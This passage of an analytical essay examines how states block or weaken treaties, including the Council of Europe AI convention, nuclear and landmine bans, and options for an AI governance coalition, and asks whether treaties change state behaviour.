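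Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that negotiations in April 2027 will deal with the new text rather than the framework members approved in 2025. The World Resources Institute, in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), blamed "a handful of countries" and said that most members backed the framework's core design. The institute favours strong climate rules, but its account fits the sequence of events. Opponents had no veto under majority voting, but a simple majority for delay was enough to start a renegotiation.

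### The case for consensus

IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote in December. He argued that forcing a divisive decision could complicate the later work of writing guidelines, applying the rules and certifying compliance. This is a practical argument for consensus even where the rules don't require it, because governments that lose a vote can be slow to carry out the result, and an emissions rule depends on many of them to inspect ships and report honestly.

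The argument is stronger for weapons, where the restraint of a few states matters most. A majority could adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons over Russian and American objections, but it would bind neither country unless that country joined. Consensus keeps both in the discussion and ensures that they help write any treaty they accept. Supporters of consensus in the Working Group went further and said that it underpinned multilateral cooperation in general.

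Consensus also protects states in the minority, mainly from a treaty's indirect effects. A state can avoid a treaty's duties by refusing to join, but it may need a veto to avoid the effects of other states joining. If other countries applied new shipping rules to every vessel in their ports, an objecting state's ships would have to comply there too. Pakistan could stay out of a fissile material treaty, but it would then face pressure to stop production while India kept its existing stocks. Small states that lack the means to retaliate have particular reason to value a veto.

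None of this justifies a veto over every procedural step. Russia could have let the agenda pass and still refused a treaty later. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Many other forums let a majority settle disputes about procedure. A body could do the same and still require consensus for the final text, although governments would then argue about which decisions count as procedural.

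### Telling obstruction from honest objection

Negotiators need to know whether a state wants a different agreement or no agreement, because concessions can win over only a state that wants a different one. They cannot observe the state's motives, but they can check whether its objection concerns the treaty's subject, what it says it would accept, and when it first raised the objection.

| Objection | Does it concern the subject? | Did the state say what it would accept? | When did it object? |
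|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan on fissile material | Yes | Yes, a treaty that also deals with existing stocks | Early and consistently, apart from its brief assent in 2009 |
| Russia on EU observers | No | Yes, in detail | Just before the review conference |
| Russia on the word "negotiate" | Yes | Only by rejecting successive compromises | Others knew of its opposition beforehand |
| United States on outside donors to the fund | Yes | Not clearly | In the last year of the talks |

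Meyer used a version of the second test in August, when he told delegations that disliked a passage to propose "clear and concrete alternative wording". Such wording gives the other delegations something to bargain over. A state can easily game the test by repeatedly proposing wording it knows others will reject, so it helps to check whether the state accepts a compromise that meets its stated concern.

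A change of position between a small group and a formal meeting is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. Diplomats in small groups often work without final instructions. In February, for example, France delayed its answer on four paragraphs because it was waiting to hear from Paris. Staff also rotate, and by 2026 only a handful of delegates had taken part in the preparatory work on scientific advice before the 2022 conference. Repeated, unexplained reversals by the same government on several subjects would be stronger evidence.

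Comparing a state's objections with its policy at home can also help. According to Tan, a 2023 Pentagon directive contains several safeguards similar to those that American and Russian diplomats removed from the September text. The United States could therefore hardly argue that such safeguards were impossible to apply. It might still object to making them international obligations, which is an honest position. The Trump administration had also ordered a revision of the directive. If the new version drops the safeguards, the American objection will be consistent with domestic policy and harder to answer.

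Pakistan does well on most of these tests, yet the fissile material talks have not begun. Its objection can be met only if states with larger stocks agree to discuss them, and those states have their own reasons to refuse. Calling Pakistan obstructive does not change what they would have to agree to. By contrast, a majority could have removed Russia's conditions on EU speeches from the weapons talks if it had been able to settle the agenda.

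## How is a treaty weakened while it is being written?

A government that dislikes a treaty can weaken what the text requires instead of blocking the talks. This usually attracts less blame and leaves the government free to join. Negotiators do this with a fairly small set of drafting devices. The clauses below come from an imaginary treaty on frontier AI.

| Device | Strong clause | Weakened clause |
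|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | "Frontier model" means any model that matches the most capable models on agreed tests. | "Frontier model" means a language model that took more than 10²⁷ operations to train in a single run. |
| Exempted sector | This treaty applies to all frontier models. | This treaty applies to all frontier models except those that serve national security. |
| Weaker verb | Each party shall test frontier models before release. | Each party should test frontier models before release. |
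| Qualifier | Each party shall admit inspectors within two days. | Each party shall admit inspectors as appropriate. |
| Deference to national law | Each party shall prohibit the release of a model that fails its tests. | Each party shall, in accordance with its domestic law, prohibit the release of a model that fails its tests. |
| Self-reporting | Inspectors shall count the AI chips in each party's data centres. | Each party shall report the number of AI chips in its data centres. |
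| Unreachable entry into force | This treaty enters into force after ten ratifications. | This treaty enters into force after every state with a large data centre has ratified it. |
| Unfunded body | Each party shall pay a fixed share of the inspectorate's budget. | Parties may contribute to the inspectorate's budget. |
| Easy exit | A party may withdraw on two years' notice if it explains its reasons. | A party may withdraw at any time on one month's notice. |

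Definitions and exemptions determine what a duty covers. Under the weakened definition, a company could keep its model outside the rules by splitting its training into two runs, each below the limit. Russia's proposed thresholds for pathogens would have protected hostile work in a similar way. An exemption is easier to spot, but its scope depends on who decides what falls under it, and a government that can label any project as national security can exempt any project it likes.

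Replacing "shall" with "should" turns a duty into advice. Drafters can also keep "shall" and weaken what follows it. A state that "shall seek to ensure" something has to try but doesn't have to succeed, and other states will struggle to prove that it didn't try. "As appropriate" lets the state that owes the duty decide when it applies. A state normally can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but a clause that requires action only "in accordance with domestic law" can give it that excuse.

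The other devices weaken a treaty without changing the duty itself. With self-reporting, the main evidence of a breach has to come from the state that committed it. An inspectorate with wide powers can be left without staff if its budget is not secure. A demanding condition for entry into force lets a few states keep the treaty from binding anyone, as with the nuclear test ban. Easy exit lets a state leave as soon as compliance becomes burdensome, which may be when the others most need it to stay.

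All of these devices have honest uses. A reference to domestic law may reflect a constitution that no government can change quickly, and "as appropriate" can let one text suit countries with several AI laboratories and countries with none. One soft clause is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. How a clause changes across successive drafts is more informative.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

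The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The negotiations took two years and included the EU and 11 non-member states, among them the United States, Canada and Japan. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the talks from interviews and press reports and finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated them.

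Some of the weakness in the Council of Europe's AI treaty comes from a choice made before the talks began. The treaty is a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states to decide how to apply them. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 preparatory study gave three reasons for this form: detailed rules might be premature, more states would accept general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

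The committee's chair wrote the first full text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The table compares it with the final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published as number 225 in its treaty series.

| Subject | Draft of June 2022 | Final text | Who wanted the change, according to Hoxtell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same coverage as public bodies | Full duties for public bodies and their contractors; each state chooses how to address risks from other companies | United States, with Britain, Canada and Japan |
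| National security | No general exemption | States need not apply the convention | The EU; the United States objected |
| National defence | Excluded | Excluded | No change |
| Research | Covered | Mostly excluded until a system is available for use | Governments in general |
| Prohibited uses | Some social scoring, and biometric identification by public authorities | Each state assesses whether it needs any bans | Not stated |
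| Monitoring | Periodic consultations; independent national supervisors | Regular conference; reports by each state on itself; independent national supervisors | Not stated |
| Ratifications needed | Six | Five | Not stated |

### Companies

The 2022 draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention applied "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the chair issued that July, dropped those words, and its new article on scope did not mention companies. An asterisk marked the article as the chair's own proposal, which the committee had not yet discussed, so he may have been anticipating objections.

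The December 2023 draft (Council of Europe, 2023) offered three options for how the treaty would apply to companies. One still made no distinction between public and private bodies. Another required only "appropriate steps" on companies, and the third required states to address the risks from companies "progressively".

The Commission wanted the convention to cover companies unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. Either plan would have let a government exempt its companies, so the dispute was largely about which governments would have to explain their choice. Under the opt-out plan, the United States would have had to publicly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty.

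Hoxtell reports that American negotiators said from the beginning that they could not accept binding rules for the private sector. One reason was that President Biden could direct federal agencies and their contractors under existing law, but Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies. Early British comments were consistent with this position. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, several other delegations asked for the treaty to cover companies, but Britain did not.

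The opt-in prevailed, but the Commission secured one condition. Each state must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The second option can require very little. Stoyanova points to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which accepts "administrative and voluntary measures" and does not insist on new laws. A government could argue that a voluntary code, like the one American technology executives accepted in September 2026, was enough.

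The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported. Hoxtell found that companies said little in the talks because they realised early that the treaty would not directly impose new duties on them, and fewer attended after the July 2023 draft came out.

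### Security, defence and research

The two main negotiators swapped positions on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on surveillance. The Commission could not agree because EU members had given it no mandate to do so. They had also insisted on keeping national security out of the EU's own AI Act. Each side therefore resisted duties that went beyond its domestic law.

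The wording of the exemption also became looser. One option in the December 2023 draft exempted activities that protect "essential" security interests "if" states conduct them in line with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". The "if" made lawfulness a condition of the exemption, so the convention would have covered an unlawful surveillance programme. In the final text, lawfulness is only an assumption. Hoxtell counts the reference to human rights law as a success for civil society. It was better than no reference, but an earlier option was stronger, and human rights law applies to such programmes in any case.

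Defence was never at stake. The Council of Europe's statute excludes it from the organisation's work, and the 2022 draft excluded it too.

The research exemption matters most for frontier AI. Civil society groups wanted duties to apply from the design stage, but officials feared that this would stifle innovation. As a result, a company can train a dangerous model and keep it in-house without coming under the convention, unless testing the model could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

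### How the safety clause shrank

The article on the safety of AI systems changed in every published version, including the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

| Version | What each state would owe |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Ensure that adequate safety, security and robustness requirements are in place |
| January 2023 | The same, but "in accordance with its domestic law" |
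| July 2023 | "Take appropriate measures to ensure" that such requirements are in place |
| December 2023 | In brackets, an option to "promote" safety, with requirements as something states "could" adopt |
| Final text | Take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability, which could include requirements on quality and security |

A country with no safety requirements for AI would have been in breach of the first version of the article. It could probably comply with the last version, which no longer contains the word "safety", by publishing advice.

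Individual rights were also weakened. The 2022 draft gave everyone "the right to know" when they were dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. Stoyanova notes that the final text contains neither the right nor the option. States must only "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are notified. By January 2023, before the committee's first reading of the revised draft, a duty to make bans legally possible had replaced the list of prohibited uses. Under the final text, each state only has to assess whether it needs any bans.

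### Monitoring

The monitoring provisions were weak from the start and did not get weaker overall. No published version provided for international inspectors. The 2022 draft required governments to consult one another and to set up independent national supervisors with enough money and trained staff. The final text keeps the requirement for independent supervisors and adds a duty for each state to write its own report, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

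A Conference of the Parties will receive the reports, but it will adopt its rules of procedure only after the convention enters into force. The first states to ratify will therefore have a lot of influence over how closely it examines the reports. Hoxtell reports doubts about whether the Council of Europe can support the convention in the long term, because expelling Russia in 2022 worsened its budget problems.

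### Who was in the room

Civil society groups could attend the committee's plenary sessions but not the separate drafting group where governments negotiated the text. Statewatch, citing the news site Euractiv, reported that the United States had asked for a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. The committee took no formal decision on the request, but the secretariat recorded one in the minutes. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the secretariat had acted under American pressure because it wanted the United States to sign the treaty.

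Hoxtell reports that Britain and some EU members, like the United States, wanted confidentiality, and that the European Commission gave up its initial preference for open drafting. Officials said that leaks were complicating the talks and that delegations would speak more frankly in private. CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*, a critique from an advocacy group, objected that states from outside the Council of Europe sat in the drafting group while civil society did not.

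The groups had little time to comment on drafts, and because the drafting group's papers were confidential, they could not consult their own members about them. They still had some influence. Hoxtell credits them for the treaty's duty to assess the impact of AI systems on human rights, but the 2022 draft already required states to adopt a method for such assessments, so the groups may have preserved that duty rather than added it.

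Secrecy also makes it hard to establish who weakened which provisions. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in 2025, the secretariat said they were not open to the public. She points out that the organisation has kept such papers confidential since the 1960s, so the refusal was not specific to AI. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, including one from the Commission and one who had represented a government in the talks. Press reports support what they said about companies, but nobody outside the talks can check their accounts against the record. Hoxtell does not say who asked for the softer safety clause or the removal of the bans.

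### Who has joined

Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026: the EU, 15 European members of the Council of Europe, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved this by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

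The convention enters into force at least three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It is not yet in force in December 2026. If four more signatories ratified it before the end of the month, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. The EU joined on behalf of 27 countries, but it counts as one party and is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the three ratifications from members will probably have to come from the other 15 European signatories.

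### Did the compromises pay off?

Defenders of the convention argue that softer terms kept the United States and other non-European states involved, and that general principles will remain useful as the technology changes. Germany, France, six other EU members and the Commission put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text. This was easy for them because the AI Act already bound them to stricter rules. Hoxtell partly agrees with the defenders, and thinks the compromises made the treaty more durable and attractive but probably less effective.

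Ratifications so far give little support to the argument about participation. Of the 11 states from outside the organisation that took part, five have signed and none has ratified. The four governments that pressed for the softer clause on companies have all signed, but none has ratified. The only party that has ratified wanted the stricter clause. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under Donald Trump.

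It may be too early to call this a failure. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which Hoxtell treats as a precedent, took 31 months to enter into force, and the United States ratified it only in 2006. The AI convention has been open for signature for 27 months. Negotiators in early 2024 also could not know who would win that year's American election. But the delay holds back the wide membership the compromises were meant to secure. Countries that took no part in the talks, such as Brazil and South Korea, can join only if invited, and only once the convention is in force.

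The argument about adaptability is harder to test, because no party has to apply the convention yet. Broad principles can cover systems that nobody foresaw, and Stoyanova expects courts to use them when they interpret human rights law. She therefore argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker than detailed ones. A court could read the same words more strictly as AI becomes more dangerous. But every party has to accept an amendment, so any one of them can block changes that would strengthen the text.

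### Telling dilution from reasonable compromise

A weaker clause can be worth accepting if it brings in a state whose behaviour matters and still obliges that state to do something new. Negotiators can check this by asking what each government would have to change to meet the remaining duties.

The convention would require the EU to change almost nothing at home. The EU's decision to sign, which Stoyanova quotes, provides for implementing the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) shows a similar clause in the proposed decision on ratification. The EU may still gain influence over other countries' rules.

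The American case is less clear. In 2024, the convention's duties on public bodies largely matched an executive order that Biden had issued, so joining would have changed little at first. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If the convention had been in force for the United States by then, his administration would still have owed the other parties some safeguards in the government's use of AI. A duty that repeats current policy can therefore matter later if the state ratifies before the policy changes.

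A country with no AI law would have to do the most to comply with the convention. It would have to set up an independent oversight body and a way for people to challenge decisions made with AI, and report on both. Hoxtell thinks the convention may appeal particularly to such countries. Few of them develop powerful systems, so the convention's remaining duties would probably bring the most change in places where AI companies are least active.

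By this test, the clause on companies did less damage than its critics feared. Each state chooses how to treat its companies, so the clause did not limit the obligations that willing states could accept. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the convention's obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The safety clause is a clearer case of dilution, because it is weaker for everyone, including governments that would have accepted the 2022 wording. Negotiators who have to give way on a duty can limit the damage by keeping the strong version in the text and requiring any state that wants the weaker one to choose it publicly.

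## What can the other states do when one blocks?

When one state blocks a treaty, the others have alternatives to accepting a weaker text or waiting for the objector to change its mind. They can take the draft to a body that votes, negotiate the treaty elsewhere, or start with a small group and put states that stay outside at a disadvantage. In 2001 the supporters of the biological weapons protocol tried none of these alternatives because they thought a protocol without the United States would achieve little. Supporters of five other treaties went ahead despite opposition.

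| Treaty | Way round the veto | Ratifications needed | In force | Outside it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Vote in the General Assembly | 44 named states | No | Nine of the 44, including the US, China and Russia |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | New forum | Any 40 | 1999 | US, China, Russia, India |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | New forum | Any 30 | 2010 | US, China, Russia, India |
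| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Vote in the General Assembly | Any 50 | 2014 | US, Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | UN conference that could vote | Any 50 | 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### Taking the text to a vote

On 20 August 1996 India stopped the Conference on Disarmament from sending the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to New York. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996), the ambassador, Prakash Shah, objected that the treaty banned explosions but let the nuclear powers improve their weapons by other means, and that those powers refused to commit to eliminating their arsenals within a "time-bound framework". India had said what it would accept, and its objection was about the treaty's subject.

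Australia then submitted the text to the General Assembly as a draft resolution. In the United Nations' *Press Conference on Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by Australian Ambassador* (1996), Richard Butler argued that the Assembly would have had to adopt the text in any case, so the treaty would be just as binding by this route. He opposed amendments because he thought the text was too finely balanced to reopen. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September, three weeks after India's veto. The vote was 158 to 3, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India, according to *30 years later* (2026), an account by IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons.

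But the text contained another veto, because the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states ratify it. These states all took part in the Conference's 1996 session and had nuclear reactors. Some nuclear powers wanted this condition so that they would not have to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. Shah complained that negotiators had rewritten the clause after India announced that it would not sign, and had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto". India proposed copying the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed any 65 ratifications, but the others refused. The test ban now has 179 ratifications, so it would have entered into force long ago under India's rule.

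The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states whose ratification is missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The clause requiring these states to ratify was meant to reassure each that it would not be bound alone, but it also lets each cite the others' failure to ratify as a reason for its own. Butler had expected the parties to find a solution at the conferences that the treaty provides for after three years. A declaration from one of these conferences, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, expresses regret that the required states have made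 no further progress "for many years".

The treaty may still have influenced governments. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out all the confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature, and none of the three had signed it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because states that wanted to test had a reason not to sign, and the five recognised nuclear powers had all carried out their last tests before the Assembly voted. The treaty probably made it harder for those five to start again. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, notes that Bill Clinton kept the American moratorium on testing after the Senate rejected the treaty. The Arms Control Association points out that Russia, as a signatory, is still obliged not to act against the treaty's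 purpose. In late 2025, however, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

The treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide network of seismic and other stations to detect explosions. But no party can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) also reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

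Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty took the same route in 2013 after three states blocked consensus. They let the treaty enter into force once any 50 states had ratified it, even if the largest arms exporters had not, and it did so within 21 months. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020. The United States signed, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, and Russia never signed, so the treaty does not bind two of the largest exporters.

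### Leaving the forum

The landmine ban began outside the UN. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, working by consensus, tightened the rules on mines without banning them. That October Canada gathered governments that wanted a ban and challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign one. The negotiating conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so when the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, the others could refuse. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, and 107 states adopted a ban on them in Dublin in May 2008, before signing began in Oslo.

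Supporters of these bans argue that they also restrain states that never joined, by making the weapons disreputable. Their best example is the United States, which never joined the landmine ban. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that it produced no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the banned types until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

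The dates weaken this argument. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the shipments to Ukraine broke a 32-year American moratorium on exports, which began about five years before the treaty. Egypt similarly dates its own moratorium on production and exports to the 1980s, in a compilation of non-members' positions by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The ban did not start these policies, though it may have helped to prolong them.

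Other outsiders changed little. Landmine Monitor reports that Russia and Myanmar use mines widely and that both, like India and South Korea, appear to keep production capacity. American restraint has also weakened. Abramson reports that in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 limits on where American forces may use mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The ban has done more where governments accept it. The mine-clearance charity MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025.

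Five of the landmine ban's 166 members have now left it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), found that the most important reason for Finland's decision was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million and start production in 2028.

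All five states border Russia, which never joined the ban. They gave up a weapon that their most dangerous neighbour kept, and accepted this only while they thought they could defend themselves without it. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, so the threat doesn't fully explain why the five left.

The treaty doesn't allow a withdrawal to take effect during an armed conflict, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension either, but they could not make Ukraine comply.

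### Banning a weapon without its owners

In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a UN conference that the nuclear-armed states boycotted. The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (Norwegian People's Aid, 2026) counts 74 parties and 25 further signatories at the end of 2025, none of them nuclear-armed. The number of warheads available for use has risen every year since the treaty's adoption, from 9,272 to 9,745.

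The members of the nuclear weapons ban agree easily. They ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 by adopting a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to agree on anything at their review in May. But the governments most likely to object to the ban's declaration, which rejects nuclear deterrence, were not members. Even without those governments, the conference postponed a trust fund for victims of nuclear weapons, which would have cost the ban's members money.

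Norwegian People's Aid found 43 states whose conduct conflicts with the nuclear weapons ban, and all of them are outside it. The treaty has therefore changed little about who holds or relies on nuclear weapons. The organisation supports the ban and argues that each new member increases pressure on the rest. It also notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention grew at a similar pace. France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, but that treaty let them keep their weapons, whereas joining the ban would oblige them to disarm.

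### Making it expensive to stay out

These treaties do little to punish a state for staying outside. In a club agreement, by contrast, members accept a limit and share something valuable, such as trade or technology, that they deny to outsiders. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures are the usual example of success.

A penalty works best if outsiders cannot replace what they lose. Suppose joining a club would cost a state 10 a year, while exclusion would cost it 15 in the first year. If the cost of exclusion then falls by 3 each year as the state's own industry learns to make what it used to import, staying out costs less than joining from the third year on.

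| Years the government looks ahead | Total cost of joining | Total cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 36 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 |
| 7 | 70 | 45 |

A government that worries about the next three years joins the club, while one that plans for five or more stays out and builds its own industry. Once that industry exists, the members have nothing left to threaten that government with. They can delay this by controlling something very hard to copy, or by asking for less.

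Nuclear exporters tried excluding India after its first nuclear test in 1974. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and gradually cut off most nuclear sales to the country. India built its own reactors and tested again in 1998. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had signed neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the test ban. In return, India opened more of its civilian reactors to international inspectors and repeated its promise not to test. Exclusion probably slowed India's nuclear programme and gave the exporters something to trade, but it did not bring India into either treaty.

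Outsiders also need to believe that the penalty will end if they comply. American chip controls give China no reason to accept a limit, because no safety rule that Beijing could adopt would restore its access to the most advanced chips. The controls instead encourage China to make its own.

### What a coalition without Washington or Beijing could do

The General Assembly could adopt an AI treaty without the United States or China, but the treaty would leave out the leading developers. Its drafters would also face the same problem as those who wrote the test ban's entry clause. Requiring both countries to ratify would let either one keep the treaty from taking effect, while requiring neither would mean it could take effect without limiting any leading laboratory. The drafters could avoid this choice by having duties on testing and reporting start after any 20 ratifications, and limits on training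 start only after both countries had joined.

Some members of a coalition could set safety conditions for selling AI models in their markets. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell models in Europe, and a larger group of states could refuse to admit any model that hasn't had an independent safety test. The larger the market, the more customers a company would lose by staying out. But companies can still withhold products, as Meta did with some of its models in the EU in 2024. A sales rule also wouldn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally, which might be the most dangerous kind.

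A coalition would have more power over training through chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory they need. If these producers limited output, or limited sales to all buyers, they could slow both American and Chinese laboratories. In Gan's model, slower growth in compute would also make a later pause easier to sustain.

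Sceptics can point out that these producers depend on the United States, the country they would be restraining. It protects South Korea and the Netherlands, arms Taiwan, and can legally restrict exports of ASML's machines because they contain American parts. The United States threatened other governments over a charge on shipping emissions, and it would probably go further to protect its lead in AI. China would develop its own chip industry faster. A chip club that included the United States would be far easier to form, but China would see it as an extension of the current controls unless the limits applied to American companies too.

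Shared testing is the easiest first step because it needs nobody's permission. The states behind the Paris Call could agree on common tests, run them on every released model and publish the results. They would then have trained staff and accepted methods ready for a wider treaty, much as the nuclear test ban's monitoring network was running long before anyone could hold an inspection. However, instruments in other countries can detect an underground explosion without the testing state's cooperation, while outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

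Supporters of a coalition can fairly argue that waiting for both powers lets them decide when everyone else acts, and that China's late entry into the Arms Trade Treaty shows that absent states sometimes join eventually. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty support the sceptics. Finland, whose president helped launch the call to keep frontier models under human control, is now buying landmines, which it had promised to give up, because Russia never made the same promise. Members of an AI coalition would face a similar choice about whether to stay in the treaty if they could build frontier systems themselves and a hostile state outside it already had them.

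## Do treaties change what states do, and what set the successful ones apart?

Finland destroyed about a million landmines after joining the ban in 2012. The treaty may have changed Finnish policy for a decade, or Finland may have joined because it already felt safe enough to do without mines. The same uncertainty affects almost every treaty, because nobody can observe what a member would have done if it hadn't joined.

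### What the statistics show

The broadest attempt so far to measure what treaties achieve is a 2022 review in *PNAS* by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records, found 224 quantitative studies, and combined the results of the 82 that gave enough detail. The review covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers.

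Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some results were the opposite of those intended. For example, Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

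Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because members can retaliate against violations. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade agreements rest on mutual concessions, whereas human rights treaties give states no comparable interest in each other's compliance. A government can respond to a broken tariff promise by raising its own tariffs, but gains nothing by mistreating its own citizens because another government has done so.

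The review is a poor guide to arms control because it left out agreements between only two countries, including most of the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. Large arms treaties are also hard to study statistically. Because 193 states belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, researchers have almost no non-members to compare them with, and few states ever had chemical weapons to give up. A finding of no measurable effect on security may therefore reflect a shortage of data.

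To compare studies that measured different things, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A fall of 2 points with a standard error of 1 gives the same z-statistic as a fall of 20 points with a standard error of 10. The method is better at separating effects from chance than at showing how large they are.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also did better, and effects looked larger when studies measured them from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change governments' behaviour. But governments may also sign when they are already changing their policies, and treaties from smaller forums may do better because the states involved already agree.

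### Do states join only what they already mean to obey?

A much narrower study shows how this can mislead. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which bars them from restricting payments for imports and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted these payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not. This 50-point gap could be mistaken for a large effect of accepting the article.

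The IMF, however, encourages countries to remove their restrictions before they sign. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) reports that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, beginning about four years before signature. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as income, but a government's determination to reform is hard to measure and affects both whether it signs and whether it complies. After correcting statistically for such hidden factors, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

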